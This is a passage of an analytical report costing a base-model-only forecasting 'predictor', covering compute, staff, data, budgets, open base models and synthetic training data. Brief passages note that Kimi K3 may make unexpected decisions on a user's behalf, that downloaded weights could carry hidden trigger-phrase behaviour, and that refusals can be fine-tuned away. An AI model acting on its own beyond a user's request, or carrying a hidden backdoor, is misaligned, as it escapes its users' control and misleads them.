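A team that only wanted a base model is a better comparison for a predictor. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes how a newly formed group trained one from scratch in three months. The model has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. The team first ran two pilots of the same model, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and then did the main run on 11.8 trillion tokens. The pilots therefore added about a third to the main run's compute, a multiplier of 1.3.

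The pilots were worth running. After 1 trillion tokens, the first pilot averaged 47.8 on 22 benchmarks, the second 52.0 and the main run 56.8. Between runs, the team and its AI agents traced faults to varied causes, including a setting that balances the load between experts and a batch of repetitive synthetic text. The results don't show which fix produced which gain, because the data and the recipe changed together.

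But a multiplier of 1.3 is too low for a whole programme. It leaves out the compute for filtering web pages, generating training examples and running test fine-tunes. The main run was also small, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or one-fiftieth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and problems that never appear at that size can ruin a bigger run. For a project that follows published recipes, a multiplier of 2 to 4 seems reasonable. The upper end is what MiniMax spent with its video models included, and the lower end is a judgement that leaves some room above the new team's pilots.

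Only a project that stays behind the frontier gets this discount. The leading labs don't publish the recipes for their largest runs, so an independent project would have to rediscover much of what the labs know to match those runs, and would pay something like the full multiplier. A leading lab that trained the predictor itself would already have done this research.

### Staff, data and failed runs

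Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. In their accounting, the rest went to hardware and energy, so each dollar spent on compute came with 41 to 96 cents of staff cost.

More recent company accounts are at least compatible with this. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* puts OpenAI's 2024 research and development expenses at $7.81 billion. If $5 billion of that was compute, the other costs came to 56 cents per dollar of compute. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reports, using Epoch AI's figures, that research compute made up 58% of all spending at Z.ai. So everything else, including sales and customer service, came to at most 72 cents per dollar of research compute.

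But these percentages don't carry over to a predictor, because a run on ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many people. Suppose a follower spent $19 billion on research compute over three years, the top of the range worked out below. At 41 cents per dollar, its staff would cost $2.6 billion a year. That would pay for about 5,300 people at an assumed $500,000 each, which was Anthropic's entire headcount in September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A project with no products or customers could probably manage with 200 people, or $100 million a year. If its annual run cost only $20 million, though, that $100 million would be the largest item in the budget, and the project would need a much smaller team.

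Data costs depend heavily on whether the project uses synthetic text. *No Second Run* describes six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, which turned raw pages, documents and code into 1,053 subsets. Most of the cost of that work is labour and ordinary computing. For synthetic text, the project must also pay for a model to write it. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists DeepSeek's prices at the launch of V4: $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for the small V4-Flash, and $1.74 and $3.48 for V4-Pro. Rewording 8 trillion tokens of web text, about the amount of synthetic text Arcee made for Trinity Large, would cost $3.4 million with Flash and $42 million with Pro. The second figure is twice the likely cost of V4-Pro's pretraining run, so a project on that scale would use the cheaper model for most of the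 rewording or run an open model on rented chips.

Failed training runs add to the cost. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates a report in the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a relatively serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The report attributes V4's delay partly to the move and to disagreements inside the company. The multipliers of 4 to 10 already include failures like this one, because they are based on the companies' total spending. The follower's 2 to 4 includes only a modest allowance for them.

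An average also hides how failure would affect a small project. If one run in four had to restart from its halfway point (an invented rate), the expected loss would be an eighth of a run per year, but the project would lose nothing in most years and half a run in a bad one. A donor-funded project with money for exactly one run might then end up with no model. It would need a reserve of at least half a run, or a contract that let it extend its chip rental.

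### How a predictor goes stale

A predictor-only model falls behind most obviously because its knowledge gets old. Training data that ends in January won't cover an election in June, and that gap matters more for a forecaster than for a system that proves theorems. Users can paste recent news into the prompt, which helps with single facts but is a poor substitute for training on a year of background.

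A predictor also falls behind because rivals train bigger models. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance to a third of the previous year's level, with a range from a half to a sixth. Together, these trends raise "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed with unchanged algorithms, fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a predictor that went two years without a refresh would be behind by a factor of more than 200 in effective compute.

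Recipes can age quickly even within one company. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reports that the newer model has about a third as many parameters but scored higher than an updated V4-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at about a quarter of the price per token. The index tests finished models, so some of the gain comes from RL and other later training, and the difference between the two base models is less clear.

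A predictor pretrained again every year would still miss the gains that frontier models get from RL. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year. The predictor would presumably improve at roughly the slower rate.

### Updating the old model or training a new one

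The cheapest way to update a model's knowledge is to continue pretraining it on newer text. Suppose the new text for V4-Pro comes to 2 trillion tokens. Training on that alone would make the model worse at what it learned before, so the project mixes in an equal amount of old text. The update then takes 6 × 49 billion × 4 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 12% of the original run's compute, or about $2.4 million if the original run cost $20 million.

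Continued pretraining can't change the model's size or basic design, so the project keeps the old ones. Whether that is poor value depends on how fast new training runs get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the performance an AI chip delivers per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, training a new model of the same ability costs 1/(1.49 × 3), or 22%, of the original price after one year and 5% after two.

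In the V4-Pro example, a new run costs $4.5 million after a year, while cheaper chips have cut the cost of an update to $1.6 million. After two years, the new run costs $1.0 million and the update $1.1 million. So it makes sense to update once and then start a new run, and by the second year the project would want a stronger model anyway. With slower progress in algorithms, say a factor of 2, updating stays cheaper for at least another year.

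Developers seem to behave roughly like this. DeepSeek kept the V3 design through V3.1, V3.2 and two versions of R1 before introducing a new architecture with V4, according to The Decoder. But most of the improvement between those versions came from RL and other later training, which a predictor can't use. A predictor project would therefore have more reason than DeepSeek to start new runs often.

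The same trends limit how far a poor project can stretch its money by training slowly on a few chips. Suppose it spends at a steady rate and has to finish by a fixed date. An earlier start gives a longer run, of length $L$ years, but ties the project to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate $g$, the effective compute in the finished model is

$$E(L) \propto L\,e^{-gL}$$

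which is largest when $L = 1/g$. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which is Epoch AI's older estimate, $g$ is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years. That matches Epoch AI's figure of 8.6 months for the longest run worth doing, with an interval of 6 to 14 months. If the project let a small cluster work for two years, it would end up with a worse model than if it had saved the first year's money and started later.

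### Three annual budgets

The annual cost depends mostly on what the project tries to match. The three budgets below use 2026 as the first year.

The cost to **match each new frontier run** starts at about $1.5 billion, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). This is slightly above the previous section's estimate of $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion for pretraining alone. Anthropic's spending provides a check on the figure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion at an annual rate. If 10% to 23% of that went on final runs, they cost $1.2 billion to $2.7 billion a year. Anthropic releases several models a year, so $1.5 billion for the largest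 looks about right, or a bit high.

Estimates of how fast this cost grows differ quite a lot. Cottier and colleagues found a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024, with an interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5, which is about what one would expect from compute growing fivefold while chips improve 1.49-fold. Over three years, the totals are

$$1.5 \times (1 + 2.4 + 2.4^2) \approx 13.7 \qquad 1.5 \times (1 + 3.5 + 3.5^2) \approx 25.1$$

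in billions of dollars. Matsuoka expects slower growth, with compute rising 2.5-fold a year and its price falling by 10% to 25%. On those assumptions the total is between $10 billion and $12.5 billion.

To **follow a year behind**, the project reproduces last year's largest run with cheaper chips and possibly better methods. The low figures in the table assume a full year's improvement in both, which reduces the price to 22% of the original. The high figures assume only cheaper chips, which reduce it to 67%.

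The third option is to **hold spending flat**, here at $100 million a year for the final run. That amount is arbitrary. It is a fifteenth of the assumed cost of the frontier run in 2026 and five times the likely cost of V4-Pro's pretraining.

| Budget | 2026 run | 2027 run | 2028 run | Three years of runs | With research compute and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match each frontier run | $1.5 billion | $3.6–5.3 billion | $8.6–18 billion | $14–25 billion | $60–250 billion |
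| Follow a year behind | $0.1–0.4 billion | $0.3–1.0 billion | $0.8–3.5 billion | $1.3–4.8 billion | $3–20 billion |
| Hold spending flat | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9–1.5 billion |

The last column multiplies the first budget by 4 to 10 and the other two by 2 to 4. It adds assumed staff costs of $1 billion a year for the first and $100 million a year for each of the others. It leaves out licence fees for human writing and the cost of running the model for users.

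The $250 billion is the least believable number in the table. It applies a ratio from OpenAI in 2024, when the largest run cost around half a billion dollars, to a run nearly forty times as expensive. The 2028 run may also not reach $18 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest compute deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver. If research keeps its present two-thirds share of compute and final runs take 10% to 23% of research compute, Anthropic could spend about $7 billion to $16 billion a year on all its final runs. That would cover the $8.6 billion run, but for the $18 billion run the company would have to sign more deals or concentrate its spending on a single model. It may well do both. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of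 2026.

Waiting would also be expensive for anyone who wants to match the frontier. A three-year project that began in 2027 would pay $33 billion to $88 billion for its final runs, because every year's bill rises by the growth factor.

The follower's costs are more sensitive to the price of chips. Matsuoka describes a severe shortage in 2026 of memory, which makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. If the shortage lasts and computing gets only 10% cheaper each year, the top of the follower's range for 2028 rises from $3.5 billion to $4.7 billion.

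Flat spending loses ground more slowly than the dollar amounts suggest, because the project still benefits from better chips and published methods. If the frontier spends $R$ times as much in a given year, and its effective compute grows by a factor $G$ each year, the project's lag in years is

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

In 2026, $R$ is 15. Each year, cost grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5, chips improve by a factor of 1.49 and algorithms by a factor of 3, so $G$ is between 11 and 16 and the lag is about one year. By 2028, $R$ has risen to between 86 and 184, and the lag is 1.9 years. A project spending $100 million a year would therefore fall about five months further behind each year if it learned of new methods as soon as the leading labs did, though in reality it would learn of some of them late or never.

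The formula may overstate how far cheap runs fall behind. It puts a $20 million run in 2026 more than a year and a half behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek places V4 three to six months behind the best closed models. Part of the difference must come from V4's later training, most of which a predictor would not get. ChinaTalk's writers also thought the gap was wider than DeepSeek estimated.

### The falling price of a fixed level

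The price of reaching a given capability level falls as fast as the frontier's price rises, and lately it may have fallen much faster. In September 2026 Magic, an American company that builds coding models, announced that it had matched V4-Pro's base model on prediction loss with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) also describes a run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, that reached a lower loss than any public base model. Magic estimates that reaching that loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. The trends above would have cut the price of a V4-Pro-level model by a factor of about 4.5 in a year, while Magic's result implies a cut by a factor of about 40 in five months.

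Magic measured loss in bits per byte on text that it kept out of training. On private code, V4-Pro and Magic's cheaper model both scored 0.202, and Magic's larger model scored 0.194. The difference of 0.008 bits per byte adds up to 8 bits over a 1,000-byte piece of code, so the larger model gives the whole piece 2⁸, or 256, times the probability that V4-Pro does.

Held-out loss is the natural measure of a predictor, and Magic took some care in testing it. It used code from its own repositories and from startups whose private code it had bought, along with recent research papers that had few citations. It removed any test document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data. Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, checked the scores of the open models that Magic used for comparison.

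The result is weaker evidence of the model's breadth. A developer can get a lower loss by training on text that resembles the test, and Magic, which is describing its own recipe, chose both. It needed 120 times less compute than V4-Pro to reach the same loss on computer science papers, 48 times less on engineering papers and only 21 times less on mathematics papers. Magic wants a model for coding and AI research, and it gives low priority to local news, sports and facts about notable people, which a forecaster needs to know a lot about.

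Equal loss also doesn't mean equal performance on tasks. Magic's test of mathematical reasoning used correct solutions written by Kimi K3, a model with RL training. Low loss on that test means that Magic's model predicts the text of such solutions well, which doesn't guarantee that it would write one itself. *No Second Run* reports that rankings of base models by benchmark score changed after further training, so the team judged its checkpoints by fine-tuning each one a little and testing the result.

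The $0.5 million also leaves out the cost of finding the recipe. Magic attributes the gain to dozens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, and its early attempts to scale up kept failing. Research must have cost many times more than the final run here, because the research made the final run cheap. Another project would get the low price only if Magic published the recipe or agreed to train the model.

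If it did, the flat budget would look much better. $100 million would pay for about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Magic's prices. Given Magic's advantage over V4-Pro, matching that run with DeepSeek's recipe would take around 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than the 1.3 × 10²⁷ assumed for the largest closed runs of 2026. This comparison extrapolates Magic's curve to 25 times its largest run, and the closed labs very likely have better recipes than DeepSeek's. Still, a donor with $100 million might do better to spend some of it on a good recipe first than to spend it all on a large run with an ordinary one.

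Matsuoka similarly predicts that a frontier run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while the price of reproducing the previous frontier falls toward $5 million. That low price relies on applying RL and distillation to open base models. A predictor project could reuse an open base model but could not use the RL.

### Running short of text

Money isn't the only limit on matching the frontier. A larger training run needs more text as well as more parameters, and developers of the largest models will probably run short of new text from about 2027. If the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is $r$, then $D = rN$, and combining this with $C = 6ND$ gives

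$$D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

At 120 tokens per active parameter, a plausible value for a large mixture-of-experts model, the run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 160 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, the requirement rises to 360 trillion in 2027 and 810 trillion in 2028. The supply is much less certain, but a reasonable guess is that a well-funded lab could gather 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text and the rest images, audio and video. On those numbers, demand passes supply in 2027. That would happen earlier if the labs followed DeepSeek, which trained V4-Pro on about 670 tokens per active parameter, presumably because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

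Developers can repeat the data, and the first few repetitions probably do little harm. They can also make the model larger and train it on fewer tokens. For the 2028 run, a developer might do both by training a model twice the ideal size on two passes through the same 200 trillion tokens. Training compute would stay the same, but every later use of the model would cost about twice as much.

A shortage on this scale affects only the project that matches each new frontier run and, a year later, the follower. The $100 million run needs about 40 trillion tokens by the same formula, close to what DeepSeek used for its 2026 models.

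A predictor trained only on human writing runs into trouble earlier, because the project can't fill a gap with synthetic text and ordinary filters won't keep such text out of its web data. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filters out templated and mass-generated pages, but that filter would probably let through a well-written article by a chatbot.

The problem gets worse with every refresh, because the newest text, which the project needs for current knowledge, is also the most likely to be machine-written. The project could freeze the bulk of its training data at late 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and add only newer material with a reliable record of human authorship, such as court transcripts, parliamentary debates and newspapers that certify how their articles are written. In the V4-Pro example, an update needed just 2 trillion tokens of new text, but even that would be hard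 to find in such sources. A strict predictor's updates would therefore probably have to be smaller, leaving it with less information about recent events than its rivals.

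## Could the project reuse a base model that already exists?

Every model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) begins as a base model, so each leading lab has already paid for something close to a frontier predictor. Maintaining that base model and running it for a modest number of users would cost a lab perhaps $4 million to $5 million a year. Outsiders can download base models, but these are probably one to three years behind the best closed models, and the stronger ones show signs of training on text from RL-trained models.

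### What a lab would pay to keep its own

A lab has to keep its base model for a while anyway. DeepSeek trained each of V4's specialist models from the same base, first with fine-tuning and then with RL, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. If, as SemiAnalysis reports, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base, it must have kept that base for much longer. The only extra cost is therefore maintaining the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) and letting people use it.

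Storing a base model's weights costs almost nothing. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 379 billion parameters, and its weights fill 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. At the same precision, a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill 5.6 terabytes. Storing three copies would cost about $5,000 a year, assuming a price of $25 per terabyte per month.

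A lab that wanted to refresh the model later might also save the optimiser's state, the running averages that guide each update, though this would make the files several times larger. It could also resume training without that state. The K2 Team discarded the optimiser state of its largest model about halfway through pretraining and continued from the weights alone, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps.

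Security costs more, mainly in staff. A rival that stole the base model would avoid the whole cost of pretraining, so the base model needs the same protection as the finished model. In a cluster the lab already guards, this requires access rules, logs and people to review requests. Two staff at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $1 million a year. A separate secure facility would cost far more, but a lab would have little reason to build one.

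Labs already test their base models on standard benchmarks, and DeepSeek published V4-Pro's scores on 24 of them. A predictor would also need tests of its calibration on forecasting questions, and dangerous-capability tests that work on a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions. Generating sixteen 2,000-token answers to each of 10,000 questions would take 320 million tokens, or about $1,100 at V4-Pro's launch price. Four researchers to design the tests and interpret the results would cost $2 million a year.

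### Serving a model with trillions of parameters

The cost of serving depends on how many chips have to hold the model. Kimi K3 makes a good example because it is very large and its developer has published hardware advice. Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more closely linked accelerators. If each rents for $4 an hour, an assumed price for a recent Nvidia chip, 64 of them cost

$$64 \times 8{,}760 \times \$4 \approx \$2.2\ \text{million a year.}$$

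The model would fit on fewer chips. Most of K3's weights take up only 4 bits each, so the whole model needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Moonshot AI's model card on Dell's platform lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Eight B300s together have about 2.3 terabytes and would cost $280,000 a year.

The base model would need more memory than the finished one. Moonshot didn't start training K3 to work with 4-bit weights until supervised fine-tuning, which comes after the base model is made. Rounding the base model's weights to 4 bits would alter its probabilities somewhat, and those are the main thing a predictor's users want. At 16 bits, the base model would take up 5.6 terabytes and need three servers with 24 chips in total, which would cost $840,000 a year.

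Moonshot recommends the larger cluster because it produces more tokens per dollar when demand is high. K3 sends each token to 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. Across 64 chips, each chip holds 14 experts per layer, and when many people are using the model, a chip can process many tokens each time it reads an expert's parameters. With few users, most of that advantage disappears. At K3's list price of $15 per million output tokens, $2.2 million would buy about 150 billion tokens. A project that needed far fewer could use the 24 chips, or it could queue its forecasts and rent the same chips ten hours a week for about $50,000 a year.

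A lab couldn't avoid this cost by running the base model on the chips that already serve its finished model. Fine-tuning and RL change the parameters, so the base model's parameters would have to be stored in memory separately.

| Item | Assumptions, for a model the size of Kimi K3 | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Three copies of 5.6 terabytes | $5,000 |
| Security | Two staff | $1 million |
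| Evaluation | Four staff and a little compute | $2 million |
| Serving | 24 to 64 chips at $4 an hour | $0.8–2.2 million |

The total is about 0.3% of the $1.5 billion assumed for a new frontier run. Most of it is for staff, and the staff figures are guesses, but even if they were five times too low, the total would still be less than 2% of the cost of a new run. The lab could also refresh the predictor at no extra cost by switching to the base model of each new flagship.

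### The base models open to outsiders

Magic notes that the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT are not openly available. Its September 2026 comparison used the latest open base models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia. K2-Horizon and Arcee's TrueBase are also options.

Training compute gives a rough estimate of how far these open models trail the closed ones. An exact measurement would require the closed base models' scores, which nobody outside the closed labs has. The table below compares each open model's training compute with the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP assumed for the largest closed runs of 2026, and converts the ratio into years using Epoch AI's rate of fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute.

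| Base model | Released | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Years behind, by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | about 6–9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8–2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 or more |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | late 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 |
| Trinity TrueBase | January 2026 | 7.8 × 10²³ | 2.7 |

These lags are probably too long. DeepSeek estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models when it came out. Adding the eight months since then gives a lag of about a year. But that estimate is for the finished model, which gets some of its strength from RL, so one to two years seems a fair range for the base model.

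**Nemotron 3 Ultra** is about as good a predictor as V4-Pro. On private code, Magic measured 0.203 bits per byte for Nemotron and 0.202 for V4-Pro. On recent research papers, the figures were 0.406 and 0.404. Nemotron's compute figure in the table is inferred from Magic's results. On code, Magic matched V4-Pro's loss with 48 times less compute than V4-Pro used, and matched Nemotron's almost identical loss with 47 times less than Nemotron used, so the two must have used similar amounts. The same calculation on research papers gives a somewhat lower compute estimate for Nemotron.

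**Kimi K2** appears to be the last base model Moonshot has released. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base* offers the weights under a modified MIT licence, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Base* lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Moonshot's model card for the newer K3 describes only the finished model, and Magic was still using K2 as Moonshot's latest open base several weeks after K3's weights came out.

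K3 has 104 billion active parameters, about twice as many as would be expected from its ratio of active experts. If it trained on 33 to 45 trillion tokens, pretraining took 2.1 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven to nine times as much as K2. K3's recipe is also 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so K2's base trails K3's by a factor of 17 to 24 in effective compute, or about a year. If DeepSeek and Nvidia also stopped releasing base models, outsiders would fall behind as fast as the frontier advances.

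**K2-Horizon**, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, is the most open of the five. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints from every stage of training, along with 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code that produced them, nearly all under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. An outsider can choose how much of the training to accept by taking a checkpoint from before or after each stage. The finished version of its largest model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use but is weaker on expert-level science.

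**Trinity TrueBase** is the weakest and least processed. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* describes a model with 398 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The model scores 51.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, against 73.5% for V4-Pro's base. The gap is smaller on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, at 81.0% against 85.6%. TrueBase's short input limit is a more practical problem for forecasting. It accepts only 8,192 tokens at a time, perhaps 6,000 words, while V4-Pro accepts a million, so users couldn't give TrueBase much recent news.

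Arcee is also an encouraging precedent for a small project. According to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, the company spent $20 million over six months on four models, including compute, salaries, data and storage. It had never pretrained anything close to the size of the largest one, and 64 H100s had been enough for most of its earlier work. VentureBeat reports that training the largest model took 33 days.

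### How reinforcement learning gets into a base model

None of these base models went through an RL stage, but a base model can learn from RL that somebody else paid for. Suppose an RL-trained model, the teacher, answers a question $x$, and a developer adds the answers to the pretraining data. If $T$ is the teacher's probability distribution over answers and $p$ is the base model's, the average loss on those documents is

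$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right] = H(T) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,p)$$

The first term measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and training the base can't change it. The second measures how far the base's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two match. So on prompts that resemble those documents, ordinary next-token prediction pushes the base toward the behaviour that RL produced in the teacher. If the teacher's answers include arithmetic checks or corrected mistakes, the base learns to predict those too.

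K2-Horizon shows how heavily developers use synthetic data in pretraining. About 10 trillion of its pretraining tokens are synthetic, and nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The K2 Team collected about 250 million maths problems and used two RL-trained reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to generate solutions totalling 1.2 trillion tokens. It also used GPT-OSS to generate 259 million programming tasks and their solutions.

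The team didn't check most of this text for correctness. It reasonably argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sensible steps, so discarding it would lose much more good text than bad. The text was meant to teach behaviour such as planning, weighing alternatives and recovering from errors, which someone who wants a pure predictor might prefer to leave out.

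Records of agents at work enter the training data in mid-training. The K2 Team added them as soon as it began lengthening the text the model could handle at once, and used the same chat format as the finished model. Another set of documents combines human-written code changes, taken from about 21 million change requests to software projects, with Qwen3.5's guesses at the developer's reasoning before each edit.

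K2-Horizon's largest model scored 81.3% on AIME 2026, a hard maths competition, after the first of four mid-training stages, and 92.5% after the fourth. The later score is a little above that of the finished version of GLM-5.1, a larger Chinese model, even though nobody had yet applied RL to K2-Horizon itself. The K2 Team warns that these checkpoints have an unfair advantage over ordinary base models.

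Some synthetic data also introduces a reward. The K2 Team had GPT-OSS answer prompts with strict requirements, such as a word limit, and kept only the answers that a program confirmed met every requirement. Selecting answers this way resembles a single round of RL with a reward of 1 or 0, done before pretraining instead of after it. These documents total only 44 billion tokens, so the effect is probably small. A developer who applied the same filter to trillions of tokens of agent records would come much closer to training on outcomes.

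There is less evidence about the other models. DeepSeek doesn't disclose how much agentic data it added to V4's mid-training or which models produced it. Magic's test on Kimi K3's maths solutions gives some evidence about Nvidia's Nemotron.

| Base model | Private code | Research papers | Maths solutions by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
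| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |

All figures are in bits per byte, so lower is better. Nemotron is no better than V4-Pro at predicting human-written code or papers, but it is 9% better at predicting the reasoning of an RL-trained model. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia trained it on much more text of that kind. Training on more maths in general could also explain part of the gap, but Magic found Nemotron slightly worse than V4-Pro at predicting human-written maths papers.

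It is much less clear that any of this makes a base model dangerous. A worked solution to a maths problem mostly teaches methods. Agent records carry more risk because they include decisions about what to do when the instructions don't cover a situation. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it hits a minor problem or an ambiguous request. A developer who pretrained a new base model on K3's records would be training it to predict such decisions. But Tice and colleagues found that synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made a base model choose misaligned actions much less often, so the content of the text seems to matter more than whether a machine wrote it.

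### What a clean run would have to leave out

TrueBase comes closest to a predictor in the strict sense. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes three training phases in the ratio 13:4:3, so the first phase of the 17-trillion-token run ended at about 11 trillion tokens. Arcee saved TrueBase at 10 trillion, before shifting the data mix further toward maths and code and lowering the learning rate.

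Even so, if the 8 trillion synthetic tokens are spread evenly through the 20-trillion-token mix, about 4 trillion of TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens came from a model. Most of those are web text that a model reworded. Rewording keeps the content of a human document and changes its form, so it should carry over less of the model's behaviour than a solution the model wrote from scratch. Someone who objects only to agentic and RL-generated reasoning could probably accept TrueBase, but someone who wants only human text could not.

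K2-Horizon's published data make it possible to estimate what a fully clean run would lose. The K2 Team derived its final mix from a candidate with these shares:

- 12.7% maths reasoning
- 11.6% code reasoning
- 16.4% texts written to display behaviours such as planning
- 4.1% instruction data

A clean run would drop all four, which make up 45% of the tokens. It would also have to drop part of the web text, because about three quarters of what the team took from Nvidia's public web collections is synthetic.

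Roughly 10 trillion tokens of human-written material remain. The K2 Team's web collection has 6.75 trillion, a public collection of source code has 1.8 trillion, and text in other languages adds nearly 1.9 trillion, a little of it machine-translated. Only 1.9 trillion of the web tokens fall in the team's top two quality tiers. Two passes over all the material would come to nearly the 22 trillion tokens that the K2 Team used for four of its models. A final training run on 22 trillion tokens, for a model the size of the team's largest, would cost about $6 million at the efficiency assumed for V4-Pro. Recent web pages would still include some chatbot text.

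A lab that already plans to pretrain a model can get a predictor-only model more cheaply. If it adds synthetic reasoning and agent records only in mid-training, it can save a checkpoint just before then, as Arcee did, and pay only for storage. It would have cost DeepSeek almost nothing to release a checkpoint of V4-Pro from before the agentic data was added. This doesn't work if a developer mixes such text in from the start, as the K2 Team did, because no checkpoint is free of it.

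### Relying on Chinese weights

DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese, which could rule out their models for some users. Members of Congress who regard Chinese AI as a security risk have introduced bills to keep it out of federal agencies. But American companies use Chinese open models. Airbnb, for example, has built part of its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen.

If such a bill became law, a predictor built on V4-Pro would be useless for much government forecasting. Downloaded weights raise a narrower security concern than a Chinese company's online service, because a project that runs the model on its own servers sends no queries to China. The remaining risk is that someone trained the model to behave differently on certain topics or after certain phrases, which ordinary tests could easily miss. A forecaster that people consult about Taiwan or export controls would be a natural target.

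The project can now avoid Chinese weights with very little loss in prediction quality, since Nemotron is roughly level with V4-Pro. Avoiding Chinese influence altogether is harder. K2-Horizon comes from Abu Dhabi, but Alibaba's models generated hundreds of billions of tokens of its training text. If a model that generates training text has a slant on some subject, the base model trained on that text may learn part of it.

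### Why labs keep base models private

Labs have reason to withhold a base model because others could misuse it or use it to compete with them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites safety and competition as OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model's size and training methods, and these concerns apply more strongly to the weights.

A base model could be misused because it has most of the finished model's knowledge and none of its training to refuse harmful requests. Arcee warns that TrueBase isn't aligned for safety or helpfulness. If a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a pathogen, this risk is a serious objection to publishing the weights, because the developer can't take them back. The objection is weaker for developers who already publish finished models, since anyone with those weights can fine-tune the refusals away fairly cheaply.

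Competition is probably the closed labs' stronger motive for withholding their base models. Cursor has already built a product on a model that Moonshot paid to pretrain. A rival with a frontier base model could skip a pretraining run costing around $1 billion and spend its money on RL. Even access through an online service would help rivals, because exact token probabilities make a model much easier to copy than text alone does.

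The main reasons to give outsiders access to a base model are research and auditing. Arcee released TrueBase so that people could study what large models learn from pretraining data alone, before instruction tuning and other training. VentureBeat adds that companies in regulated industries could audit such a model and align it to their own requirements. Outsiders also need a base model's probabilities to check any claim that a public predictor matches the frontier on prediction loss.

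A lab could meet much of that need without releasing the weights. It could run the base model itself for vetted researchers, apply the misuse filters it already uses on its products, and return probabilities only for a short list of answers supplied by the user. A forecaster who asks whether a central bank will raise, hold or cut interest rates needs only three probabilities. Someone trying to copy the model needs long passages of output or probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so limiting both would hinder the forecaster very little.

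## How much capability is lost without reinforcement learning?

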